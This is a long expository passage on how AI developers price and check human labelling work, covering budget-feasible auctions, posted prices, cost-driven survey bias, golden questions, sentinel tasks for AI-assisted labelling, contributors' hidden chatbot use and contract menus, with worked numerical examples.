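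For cheap, general preference labels, the ceiling may already be below what any contributor would accept, at least for a developer with a small budget. The evidence supports little beyond that. The $1.30 is an estimate based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers, and the human data came from existing public collections, one of which performed much worse than another even after cleaning. The judging was also noisy, as two of the researchers agreed on only 60% of the 50 pairs of summaries they both compared. Nobody in the study wrote a geophysics test or attacked a model, and a synthetic substitute is likely to be weakest at that kind of work.

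Most of the guarantees below assume that an extra contribution never does harm and that each is worth no more than the one before. The results for one model conflict with these assumptions. It won 41% of summary comparisons before any training but 20% after $300 of human data, and it needed about $7,800 of data to return to its starting rate.

### Spending a fixed budget

An auction that works well for one job can overspend badly when the developer buys many. Suppose the developer has $100 and wants as many labels as possible, one from each contributor. Ten people have a cost of $1 each, and an eleventh has a cost of $100. The developer should hire the ten. But each of them could have bid up to $91 and still fitted within the budget alongside the other nine. Paying each winner the highest bid that would still have won therefore costs $910.

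Buying from many contributors with a fixed budget is a variant of an example in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010), which looks for rules under which contributors bid honestly and total payments stay within the budget. The simplest rule applies when all contributions are equally valuable. The developer sorts the bids from lowest to highest and finds the largest number k for which the k-th bid is no more than the budget divided by k. It hires the k lowest bidders and pays each of them an equal share of the budget or the lowest rejected bid, whichever is smaller.

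With a budget of $100 and bids of $8, $12, $15, $18, $22 and $30, the developer hires four people, because the fourth bid, $18, is below a quarter of the budget ($25) but the fifth, $22, is above a fifth of it ($20). Each of the four receives $22, for a total of $88. A developer that knew everyone's costs could have hired five people for $75.

Singer proved that this rule always buys at least half as many contributions as a fully informed developer could afford. Suppose such a developer could hire ten people with $100. The sixth to tenth cheapest cost at most $100 between them, so the sixth costs at most $20, and so does the fifth. At least five people therefore pass the test. The worst case is a group divided between very cheap and fairly expensive contributors. If five people cost 10 cents each and five cost $19.90 each, a fully informed developer could hire all ten for exactly $100. A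 developer using Singer's rule hires only the five cheap ones and pays them $19.90 each, so nearly the whole budget goes on information rent.

No rule that keeps contributors honest about their costs and doesn't use chance can guarantee more than half the value a fully informed buyer would get. Early guarantees were much weaker for contributions that differ in value and overlap, as similar training examples do. According to *On the Approximability of Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (2010), Singer's general method guaranteed only 1/112 of the fully informed value. Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and Tolias (2026), in *Repeated Descent*, give the best figure so far as 1/4.3, or about 23%. These guarantees are for the worst case, and a typical project should do far better. There is no guarantee if one contribution is indispensable to the rest, like a corkscrew among bottles of wine in Singer's example,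 because its owner can demand the entire budget.

### Posted prices

Data platforms usually post a price that people can accept or reject, rather than asking for bids. In *Bayesian Budget Feasibility with Posted Pricing*, Balkanski and Hartline (2015) study how much a buyer who knows the distribution of costs loses by posting prices, with Amazon's Mechanical Turk in mind. Their buyer sets prices so that expected spending equals the budget, then makes offers until the money runs out.

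Suppose a developer has $1,500 and 200 possible contributors, each able to do one job, with costs spread evenly from $10 to $20. If it offers $15 per job, half should accept, which uses the whole budget. Sometimes more than 100 people accept and the developer has to turn some away, and sometimes fewer accept and it has money left over. On average, it gets about 97 jobs done.

Balkanski and Hartline's general guarantee depends on k, the number of people the budget would cover at the highest posted price. If contributions don't overlap, the developer gets at least (1 − 1/√(2πk))(1 − 1/k) of the value of the best bidding scheme. That is 79% when k is 10 and 95% when k is 100. Eden and colleagues fixed a small error in the proof without changing the main result. Since most human data projects involve hundreds of people, each paid a tiny part of the budget, a developer that knows its contributors'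 costs has little reason to run an auction.

Balkanski and Hartline treat the budget as money to be spent. Eden and colleagues count unspent money as a benefit, so the price ceiling applies again. If each job is worth $24, the developer should never post a price above $17. At $17, 140 of the 200 people would accept, for a total of $2,380, so a developer with a budget of $5,000 should keep more than half of it. When a single contributor might take much of the budget, Eden and colleagues can guarantee only a fifth of the best achievable profit.

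A developer that knows nothing about costs is much worse off. Eden and colleagues prove that no honest rule can then guarantee any fixed fraction of the possible profit. Some guarantee is possible for the total value of the work, even when people arrive in random order and the developer learns only whether each accepted. *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* (2025) gave the first one that doesn't shrink as the number of people grows. Charalampopoulos and colleagues have since made it at least 200 times stronger, but it is still only 1/1046 of the value a fully informed developer could get. A developer would do better to run a small pilot to learn about costs than to rely on this guarantee.

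The developer can also do without prices. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study dividing a fixed pot among participants according to how much value would be lost if each one left. If everyone's work is equally valuable, the shares are equal. With a $100 pot and the six contributors from the example of Singer's rule, the same four people take part and receive $25 each, because a fifth would reduce the share to $20, less than that person's cost of $22. When each person's cost is small compared with the pot, the developer is guaranteed about half the fully informed value once everyone has settled on whether to join. No rule of this kind can guarantee more without using costs or chance. However, contributors bear more uncertainty than under a posted price, because their pay depends on who else joins.

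### Fixed budgets when effort is hidden

All these rules assume that the developer gets the work it pays for. If it can't see contributors' effort, it has to pay for results, and then it doesn't know in advance how much it will spend.

*Budget-Feasible Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) studies a group working on one project that either succeeds or fails, with crowdsourced data annotation as the main example. Each person either makes an effort or doesn't, and the developer sees only the outcome. If a contributor's care costs them $20 and raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%, the bonus for success must be at least $100, because care raises their chance of receiving it by only 20 percentage points. The developer has to choose which people are worth motivating. Feldman and colleagues give a fast method that guarantees a constant fraction of the best result the budget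 allows, and it works for a broad class of ways that people's efforts can combine. They also show that cutting the budget reduces the best achievable result by at most a roughly proportional amount, as long as the smaller budget is still enough to motivate any single contributor.

In annotation, a developer can usually judge each person's work separately. Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing*, study this case and require that the developer can always pay every bonus it has promised. Suppose the developer has $100 and each contributor needs the prospect of a $60 bonus. It can safely promise only one bonus at a time. If the first contributor's work fails, the developer still has the $100 and can make the same offer to someone else.

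Finding the best sequence of offers is computationally hard in general. With pass-or-fail grading, a fast method achieves at least a sixteenth as much as the best sequence. It fixes the order and the bonuses in advance and skips anyone whose bonus the remaining money can't cover. Adjusting the bonuses along the way can do better. In one constructed example, a developer who fixes them beforehand gets at most five sixths of the best result.

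Both papers assume that the developer knows each contributor's cost of effort. Singer's rule and the posted prices allow for private costs but assume that the developer can observe the work. A developer buying human data usually can't observe either the costs or the work, so none of these guarantees fully applies.

### When the price decides whose answers count

Buying from the contributors who accept the lowest prices is a poor way to find out what people think, though it is sensible for a fixed product. Those who accept a low price may hold different opinions from those who don't, even if everyone answers carefully and honestly.

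Suppose comparing two chatbot answers costs half of a population $10 and the other half $20. Low-cost people prefer answer A 80% of the time and high-cost people 40%, so the true figure is 60%. At a price of $15, only the low-cost half accepts, and the developer measures 80%. Collecting more labels at $15 would make the developer more confident in the 80% figure without bringing it closer to 60%.

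Roth and Schoenebeck (2012), in *Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply*, pointed out that any fixed price below the highest cost in the population can produce this bias. Their solution gives people with higher costs a smaller chance of taking part and then gives their answers more weight. In the example, the developer can offer a menu of two options:

- a certain job at $15
- a half chance of a job at $20

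A low-cost person gains $5 from the certain job. The half chance is worth half of $10, which is also $5, so paying an extra cent for the certain job makes that the better choice. A high-cost person would lose $5 on the certain job but break even on the half chance, so the menu separates the two groups.

Of 1,000 people, 500 take the certain job, and 400 of them choose A. The other 500 enter the draw and 250 get the job, of whom 100 choose A. The developer counts each of the 250 answers from the draw twice, to account for the people who lost. This gives the correct total of 400 + 200 = 600 votes for A out of 1,000.

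The 750 labels cost $7,500 + $5,000 = $12,500, or $16.67 each. Paying everyone $20 would also remove the bias. The menu costs a sixth less per label, but most of this saving disappears when we compare equally accurate results, because doubling an answer also doubles its random error. The table shows what $12,500 buys if the developer can approach as many people as it needs and draws exactly half of the second group. The standard error is the typical size of the random error.

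| Offer | Labels | Cost per label | Average result for A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 for everyone | 833 | $15.00 | 80% | 1.4 points |
| Menu | 750 | $16.67 | 60% | 1.9 points |
| $20 for everyone | 625 | $20.00 | 60% | 2.0 points |

For the same accuracy, the menu costs only about 6% less than the flat $20. If the developer tosses a coin for each person instead of drawing exactly half, and still doubles the answers, the standard error rises to 2.1 points and the flat price becomes the cheaper way to reach a given accuracy.

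The menu is much more useful when a few people have very high costs. If a tenth of the population has a cost of $100 and the rest have a cost of $10, a flat price must be $100 to include everyone. Offering a choice between a certain job at $19 and a one-in-ten chance of a job at $100 gives the same accuracy for about 60% less, if opinions divide as before.

*Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) derives the menu that minimises worst-case error for a buyer that knows how costs are distributed but not how they relate to answers. People with costs below some threshold all get the same chance of taking part. Above it, the chance is inversely proportional to the square root of virtual cost, so someone with four times the virtual cost gets half the chance.

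The paper's example is a health survey in which people step on a scale. Half of the population has no cost, a quarter has a cost of $4 and a quarter has a cost of $8. The budget is $7 per person. The best menu offers a certain weighing for $7.20 or a four-in-five chance of being weighed for $8. People with costs of $0 and $4 choose the certain weighing, and people with a cost of $8 choose the chance. The analyst multiplies each recorded weight from the second group by 5/4. In the chatbot example, a developer who follows this rule and has at least $15 to spend per person approached would give everyone the same chance of a $20 job.

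This correction suits preference data because a reward model learns from the shares of people who choose each answer. Reward models commonly set the gap between two answers' scores to the logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other. That gap is 1.39 when 80% choose A but 0.41 at the true 60%, so the chatbot's training would favour A more than three times too strongly. The bias can also reverse the ranking. If low-cost people choose A 60% of the time and high-cost people 20%, the majority prefers B, but a developer paying $15 will train its chatbot to give A. A pay cut like the one on Mercor's video-tagging project may therefore change whose judgments the developer collects.

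The correction works only if everyone has a real chance of being included. If some people wouldn't do the job even for $20, no weighting can recover their opinions. Contributors must also trust that the draw is fair. Both papers assume that people can't give false answers. A contributor who clicks at random would break that assumption, and the developer would count the click twice if that person came from the second group.

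## Paying for care that can only be checked by sampling

Suppose the work costs every contributor the same amount, and the developer knows that amount but can't see whether anyone is working carefully. There are no private costs for a menu to reveal, so the only problem is moral hazard. (Private costs would make that problem harder, because a bonus that motivates one contributor may be too small for another.) The developer can afford to inspect only a small share of the answers, and it has to base pay on what it finds there.

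### From golden questions to a bonus

Developers usually check care with golden questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed into normal work. Suppose a contributor spends an hour comparing pairs of chatbot answers. Base pay covers the hour, but reading carefully costs the contributor $20 more in effort than clicking at random. A careful contributor gets 95% of golden questions right, and a guesser gets 50%.

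If the bonus requires three right answers out of three, a careful contributor earns it 85.7% of the time (0.95³) and a guesser 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Care therefore raises the chance of a bonus by 73.2 percentage points. Since care costs $20, the bonus has to be at least $20/0.732 = $27.31, or about 1.37 times the cost of care. If the bonus requires at least nine right answers out of ten, care raises the chance by 90.3 points, and the bonus can fall to about 1.11 times the cost.

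| Golden questions needed | Careful contributor passes | Guesser passes | Smallest bonus | Average bonus paid for careful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 95.0% | 50.0% | $44.44 | $42.22 |
| 3 of 3 | 85.7% | 12.5% | $27.31 | $23.41 |
| 9 of 10 | 91.4% | 1.1% | $22.15 | $20.24 |
| 10 of 10 | 59.9% | 0.1% | $33.46 | $20.03 |

Every figure in the last column exceeds $20 by exactly what a guesser would earn through luck. The developer could recover this excess by lowering base pay, unless prevented by limited liability, the rule that pay can never fall below some floor. A guaranteed hourly rate can act as that floor. With a single golden question and base pay at the floor, the developer would pay more than twice what the care is worth to the contributor.

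Requiring ten out of ten for the bonus looks slightly cheaper than requiring nine, but careful people would then miss it 40% of the time. Anyone who dislikes uncertain income would want extra pay for that risk.

### When there is no right answer

Most preference comparisons can't serve as golden questions. One person prefers a short reply and another a detailed one, so a contributor who disagrees with the majority may still have been careful. The developer can't judge contributors by the finished chatbot either. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that training pools each person's labels with other people's and often with AI-generated data, and that developers then score the model on dozens of measures. A poor score comes late and is almost no evidence of who was careless.

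In this model of attention, the contributor reads each comparison properly with probability η (eta) and otherwise flips a coin to choose an answer. When contributors read properly, they choose each answer as often as the wider population would.

A developer could have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the contributor agrees. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A, and the expert is as likely to prefer it as anyone else. A careful contributor then agrees with the expert 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 50% for a guesser. A bonus that depended on one such check would have to be 12.5 times the cost of care.

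Liu and colleagues used four public preference datasets to estimate how many expert checks it takes to judge a contributor reliably. In three of them, most pairs were close calls, and even an ideal inspector who knew how the population would divide on every pair needed between 100 and 500 checks per contributor. In the fourth, the better answer was usually clear, and far fewer checks were enough. When most pairs are close calls, a developer would have to check several hundred of the 1,000 pairs a contributor might label in a week. It might as well pay the experts to do the labelling, although their work would also need checking.

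The researchers propose self-consistency monitoring instead, in which the contributor sees some pairs twice and the developer counts how often the two choices match. Differences in taste don't affect the result because the developer compares each person only with themselves. Someone who guesses will match half the time, while a fully careful person will nearly always match. The researchers set the careful person's rate at 99% in their main simulations of bonuses.

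In the 70/30 example, the formulas imply that one repeated pair is as informative as about 165 expert checks when a contributor reads nine pairs in ten.

That figure depends on careless people choosing at random each time. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent without reading either one. Swapping the order of the answers on the second showing would expose a contributor who always clicks on the left, but not one who goes by length. Repeated pairs are therefore a cheap way to catch random clicking, but the developer still needs golden questions to catch people who use lazy rules of thumb.

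### Why contributors stop just above the pass mark

So far we have assumed that the contributor is either careful or careless for the whole hour. Real contributors can be careful for most of it, which makes a pass-or-fail bonus much less effective.

Suppose the developer uses 100 golden questions over a long project, with a pass mark of 85 and a bonus of $22. Full care still costs the contributor $20, and care on a fraction of the tasks costs that fraction of $20. A fully careful contributor is almost certain to pass, but one who guesses on a tenth of the tasks still passes 97.3% of the time. Guessing on that tenth saves $2 and loses about 60 cents of expected bonus. The contributor does best by taking care on about 90% of the tasks.

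Adding more golden questions leads the contributor to read fewer tasks if the developer leaves the pass mark at 85%. With 400 questions, luck affects the score less, so the contributor can safely stop closer to the mark, and their best choice falls to reading about 86% of the tasks.

To keep the contributor fully careful, the developer has to set the pass mark close to a careful person's score. With 100 questions, the lowest mark that works is 91, and a fully careful person fails 2.8% of the time. With 400 questions, the lowest mark is 370 and a fully careful person fails 1.1% of the time, so four times as much checking removes only about three fifths of the unfair failures.

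Extra data helps far more in ordinary hypothesis testing, where a statistician uses a sample to decide between two claims, than it does in checking a contributor's work. The quality of a batch of steel doesn't change in response to the test, so the chance of a wrong decision falls exponentially as the number of checks grows. If 100 checks leave a 1% chance of error, 400 leave roughly one in 100 million. Contributors adjust the quality of their work towards the pass mark, where a little bad luck still decides the result.

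Liu and colleagues prove that the slow improvement is general. They measure a bonus scheme by its shortfall, which is how much worse off the developer is than if it could observe care directly. With n checks, the shortfall of a binary bonus, which pays a fixed sum to anyone who passes, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 checks to 400 leaves about 44% of it. The shortfall of a linear bonus, which pays a set amount for each check passed, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the same increase leaves 25%, and no scheme can shrink it at a faster rate.

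The linear bonus does better because it has no threshold beyond which more care stops earning more money. Chance also affects the average of n checks less as n grows. Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii had earlier favoured the binary bonus, finding that its shortfall shrinks exponentially, but they assumed that people choose from a few fixed levels of effort.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of checks grows, so a vendor can't use it to tell which bonus is cheaper with only ten. In the ten-question example, a linear bonus has to pay $4.44 for each right answer, because care adds 4.5 right answers on average. A careful contributor would collect $42.22, about $22 more than under the nine-out-of-ten rule. That raises the developer's total cost unless it can cut base pay by $22.

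The result also depends on contributors disliking risk. If they didn't mind risk, and the developer could fine them for failures, a single check would be enough.

### Choosing golden questions, and a test with 90 people

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extend the result on pass marks to many other kinds of work, including written answers that a reviewer scores for quality. They also conclude from the theory that golden questions should have nearly certain answers, and should look like the rest of the work so that contributors can't take care only on those questions. They suggest using a few dozen to a hundred, since contributors can learn to recognise a small set.

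Preference data contains some pairs with a nearly certain answer, and a reward model can find them. The researchers ranked the pairs in six datasets by a reward model's confidence about which answer people would prefer. On most of the datasets, the model's prediction matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the top tenth. People can then filter the pairs the model finds.

The two rules conflict, though, because pairs with a nearly certain answer are the easy ones. A contributor who skims every pair, gets the easy ones right and guesses on the close ones would pass, even though the developer presumably hired people to judge the close ones.

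The researchers tested their golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the pairs were golden questions. For half of the participants, these were ordinary-looking pairs on which a reward model's prediction was almost certain. The other half saw the same two pairs labeled as attention checks, with instructions on which response to select. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both golden questions right received a bonus worth half that amount.

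The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven pairs. With the ordinary-looking golden questions, people who got both right averaged 92.2% and the rest averaged 81.1%. With the instructed version, the averages were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions therefore separated careful from careless people by 11.1 points, compared with 7 for the instructed version.

This modestly supports the advice to make golden questions look normal. With only seven pairs per person, the difference between the two gaps is less than a third of one answer each. The seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so we can learn little from the experiment about close calls.

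We can't tell from the study by Liu and colleagues whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because both groups could earn the same bonus and nobody worked without one. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that varies the pay. Liu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary-looking questions influenced behaviour more strongly, but the larger gap between those who passed and those who failed could also mean that these questions were better at sorting people.

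### When an AI writes the first label

On many labelling platforms, an AI model now suggests an answer and the contributor corrects it. This saves time but weakens the incentive to be careful, because a contributor who accepts every suggestion will usually be right.

Suppose checking a suggestion costs 20 cents in effort and always reveals a mistake, and the developer pays for each correct final answer. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of payment by 10 percentage points, so the payment has to be at least $2 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1% it has to be at least $20, and at 0.1% at least $200. Someone who never checks still collects almost all of this money, an average of $19.80 per answer at the 1% error rate.

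Yin, Su and Li (2026) call this incentive collapse in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. They build on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises for managers in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues likewise identify common incentive schemes as one reason people rely on AI advice when their own judgement would be better.

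Golden questions don't solve the problem if the AI's suggestions on them are as reliable as on other questions, because a contributor can pass by accepting the suggestions. Checks on whether contributors agree with each other have the same weakness. Yin and colleagues prove that for any rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate p approaches zero. If contributors don't mind risk, it grows at least in proportion to log(1/p). That minimum only doubles when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, while a simple payment per correct answer has to rise a hundredfold. A developer could judge longer batches as the AI improves, so that each still contained an AI mistake or two, but it would then have to verify more answers.

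Their solution is to insert sentinel tasks, on which the AI's suggestion is wrong on purpose. Suppose 5% of tasks are sentinels and the developer pays $4 for correcting one. Checking a task then earns 5% of $4 on average, which is 20 cents and just covers the effort. A contributor who accepts everything earns no bonus at all. In the general version, a contributor who doesn't mind risk keeps adding effort e until

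ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e),

where ρ is the share of sentinels, b is the bonus, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching a mistake, and c′(e) is what that effort costs. The AI's error rate appears nowhere in the formula, so the bonus doesn't have to grow as the AI improves.

The developer can make a sentinel by altering a correct suggestion, or by reusing a wrong suggestion that a person has already corrected. Reused mistakes are harder to spot because they are real. In either case, a contributor should generally have to check the suggestion to find out whether the task is a sentinel, and the developer wants contributors to check. However, sentinels take work to prepare, and contributors spend time on tasks whose answers the developer already has.

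Yin and colleagues combined sentinels with a rule for choosing which items to send to people. In tests, the combination matched the precision of standard methods at about 80% lower cost on polling data and 70% lower cost on protein data. But the contributors were simulated and responded to pay exactly as the model assumes. Real people might lose trust in an assistant that is wrong on purpose, or might misjudge how common sentinels are.

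Sentinels also need a known answer, so they don't help with close preference judgments. They work only if the developer controls the assistant, which it can't do when contributors secretly use their own.

### Contributors who secretly use chatbots

Chatbots are a serious threat to golden questions, especially those that a reward model picked because the answer was obvious. A contributor who pastes every pair into a chatbot is likely to pass and may also look very consistent on repeated pairs.

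Vendors know that some contractors use AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, each of which can include more than 10,000 people. One said that people use AI "all the time" and regularly lose their jobs for it. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

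An internal document forbids reviewers to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for signs such as repetitive wording or very fast work, and they aren't supposed to tell contributors which signs they found. A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes deliberately choosing the worst one. The attention model covers the random choices. Someone who reliably picks the worst answer would pass a consistency check but fail golden questions.

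Such interviews can't show how common the practice is. Xu and Malkin (2026) measured it in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, using short online surveys about drones and privacy. In mid-2025, 250 people in the United States took the surveys. The researchers recorded what people typed, copied and pasted, and asked them at the end whether they had used AI. With the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Both groups had approval rates above 98%, so a high approval rate did not guard against AI use.

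The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect coordinated activity rather than ordinary people using chatbots. About 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together. But high rates aren't new on that platform. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers had used chatbots in a summarising task.

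*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 of 100 researchers who had bought written answers from crowdworkers had noticed AI-written responses. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which may mean that newcomers overlook such responses. Nine of the 155 people who completed the paper's own questionnaire admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

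None of these studies covers vetted specialists on long, well-paid projects, who have more to lose if a vendor catches them. But results for one survey ranged from 8% to 84%, which suggests that where a developer recruits may matter more than how it words its rules. No cases were flagged among 50 people on Prolific who were asked not to use AI, but the comparison group had only four flagged cases, so the difference could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced chatbot use, but at least 27.5% of participants may still have used one. Once pasting was blocked, 29.4% also gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question.

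### What time tracking can verify

Mercor offered Katya, the former journalist, a job on the condition that she install monitoring software, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language account of her experience. Such software can show that a computer was in use, which helps a vendor refuse payment for idle hours, but it can't show whether the person was reading or whether the judgement was their own.

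Xu and Malkin's measurements suggest that unusually fast work is a poor clue to chatbot use, although 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written responses in Velutharambath and colleagues' study named it as one. The median suspected chatbot user took about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that suspected chatbot users were faster. A minimum time may therefore catch people who click at random while letting chatbot users through.

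Computer activity was little better as evidence. Suspected users clicked the mouse 72 times on average, and the others 69 times. Suspected users also switched browser tabs more often, but a rule based on tab switching missed many of them and flagged many of the others. The best evidence was a record of what people copied and pasted, but collecting it is far more intrusive than using a timer. Even this record would be of limited use in ranking work, where a contributor can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and enter it with one click.

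A vendor also can't tell from logged hours why a tracker was off. Someone who switched it off to work unpaid, as some of Dzieza's interviewees did, looks the same as someone who switched it off to consult a chatbot.

Two people in Xu and Malkin's study read the answers and judged which looked AI-written. A fifth of the participants they suspected showed none of the other signs of AI use. If a vendor dismisses people on impressions like these, some honest contributors will lose their jobs, which reduces the reward for honest work much as an unfairly strict pass mark does.

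### Scoring contributors against each other

A developer without known correct answers can also use contributors to check one another. The simplest method pays people when they agree, but it pays most when everyone uses the same shortcut. If the population splits 70/30 between two options, two careful people will agree 58% of the time, while two people who always click the left option will agree every time.

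Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, treats each contributor's label as a forecast of somebody else's and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. Suppose the developer knows that when one person prefers answer A, another will prefer A 70% of the time, and that when the first prefers B, the second will prefer A only 40% of the time. A label of B then counts as a forecast that the other person has a 60% chance of choosing B. If everyone else is careful and honest, a contributor earns most by reading both answers and reporting their real preference.

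But the developer has to know those percentages in advance, and it is buying the labels partly to learn how people's preferences vary. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using a language model to estimate the equivalent probabilities for written reviews. Its guarantees depend on what the paper calls a strong assumption, that the model's predictions match the actual relationship between careful reviewers' answers.

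The main weakness of peer prediction is that it depends on everyone else being careful. If most contributors consult the same chatbot, its answer is the best forecast of what the others will say, and a contributor who reads the pair and disagrees with the chatbot will earn less. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts peer prediction to multiple-choice work in which some answers may come from chatbots. A developer that can find even a few dozen questions with clear answers can use them as golden questions, which have the advantage that their answers don't change when contributors start copying one another.

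## Why menus often fail to separate contributors when effort is hidden

Suppose a vendor lets contributors choose between $2 and $3 for each comparison that passes review. Everyone takes the $3, whether they enjoy the work or find it tedious, so the vendor learns nothing from their choice and could have just offered $3. Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* that the same is true of any menu of linear contracts, which pay a fixed share of the value of the results.

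When care is hidden, a contributor can accept an offer meant for someone else and skip the care that was supposed to make that offer unattractive to them. The menu of 50 tasks for $800 or 30 tasks for $600 avoided this problem because nobody could take the larger contract without doing the extra tasks.

### A choice between two bonuses

Suppose a contributor works for an hour and then passes or fails a check, such as one based on golden questions. A careful contributor passes 90% of the time and a guesser 50%. Working carefully costs half of the contributors $10 and the other half $20. A guaranteed hourly rate covers their time, so guessing costs them nothing extra, and limited liability prevents the developer from paying less than that rate. All amounts below are in addition to the hourly rate.

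Care raises the chance of passing by 40 percentage points, so a low-cost contributor needs a bonus of $10/0.4 = $25 to be careful, and a high-cost contributor needs $50. If the developer offers everyone $50, a careful contributor earns $45 on average. For low-cost contributors, this is $35 more than their cost of care, so the developer would like to pay them the $25 bonus instead.

But a low-cost contributor gains only $12.50 from the $25 bonus ($22.50 − $10). To make that offer as attractive as the $50 bonus, the developer has to add $22.50 in base pay, which brings the expected payment back to $45 and saves nothing. The new offer also attracts the high-cost group, who gain $25 from the $50 bonus but can collect $22.50 + $12.50 = $35 on the new offer by guessing, so they switch and stop being careful. They would stay with the $50 bonus only if the extra base pay were $12.50 or less, but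 the low-cost group needs at least $22.50 to switch.

The developer is left choosing one bonus for everybody:

| Bonus | Low-cost group | High-cost group | Average bonus paid | Best if a pass is worth | Best if an hour of care is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | guesses | guesses | $0 | under $87.50 | under $35 |
| $25 | careful | guesses | $17.50 | $87.50 to $137.50 | $35 to $55 |
| $50 | careful | careful | $45 | over $137.50 | over $55 |

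The last two columns are equivalent because care produces 0.4 extra passes. The last column suits golden questions better. The developer already knows the answers to these questions, so a right answer is valuable only as evidence of care. Care costs the high-cost group $20, but the developer should try to buy it from them only if it is worth more than $55.

### Why one contract is best for pass-or-fail work

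Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, proved that no menu can do better than the best single contract when results are pass or fail, neither side minds risk, pay has a floor, and the least demanding level of effort costs the contributor nothing. Under these conditions, the result holds whatever the specific numbers, for any number of contributor types, and whether contributors differ in their costs, their chances of passing, or both.

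The proof starts with an arbitrary menu and removes every offer except the one with the largest bonus. Nobody leaves, because anyone can accept the remaining offer and make no effort. Suppose the menu has the two offers above and a pass is worth $200. High-cost contributors chose the $25 bonus with $22.50 in base pay and guessed, which cost the developer $35 on average. With that offer removed, only the $50 bonus is left. If they still guess, they earn $25 on average, and the developer saves $10. In any menu, contributors who don't mind risk have already picked the offer that pays most for the effort they intend to make, so any other offer pays them no more for the same effort.

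They also have a reason to try harder. At a $50 bonus, care is just worth its cost, and their chance of passing rises from 50% to 90%. Each extra pass is worth $200 and costs $50, so the developer gains another 0.4 × $150 = $60. In general, the gain from the change in effort is

(new chance of passing − old chance) × (value of a pass − bonus).

Neither factor is negative, because a larger bonus never makes people less careful, and a developer whose bonus exceeds the value of a pass would do better to pay no bonus. Removing the other offers therefore never lowers the developer's profit on any type. Any extra base pay in the remaining contract brings the developer nothing in return, so the best contract has none.

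Menus can separate contributors if the developer can see effort. In one of Gottlieb and Moreira's examples, scaled up here, working costs one type $30 and leads to success two thirds of the time. It costs the other type $20 and leads to success one third of the time. A developer that can see who is working offers a choice between $45 for a success and a flat $20 for working. The first type breaks even on the $45 contract and the second on the flat $20, and each would lose money on the other contract. If the developer can't see who is working, both types take the flat $20 and do nothing.

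The theorem also holds for finer grading schemes if care shifts the chances of the grades in the same proportions for everyone. For example, for every two percentage points that care takes off the chance of "fail", it might always add one to the chance of "pass" and one to the chance of "excellent". All contributors then agree on which contract gives the stronger incentive, as they do when contracts differ only in one bonus. Small departures from this pattern usually don't change the conclusion.

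In Laffont and Tirole's model, a supplier's effort reduces its cost by a definite amount. Gottlieb and Moreira let luck affect the cost too, and give the supplier a floor on its pay. Under their conditions, the regulator should offer a single contract instead of a menu, which they suggest is one reason menus are so rare in real procurement. If suppliers can also secretly inflate their costs, the contract should typically be a price cap with a safety net, which pays the supplier a set amount or its actual cost, whichever is higher. A data vendor's version would pay contributors for four hours on every rubric, or for the hours worked if a rubric took longer. This weakens the case for letting contributors choose between hourly and per-task pay, at least when luck has a large effect on how long a task takes.

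### When even careless work is costly

The proof requires all contributors to stay after the developer removes their offer from the menu. Some may leave if pay is entirely per task, because even careless work takes time. *Supplement to "Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard"* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2022) shows that in that case a menu can be optimal even with pass-or-fail results.

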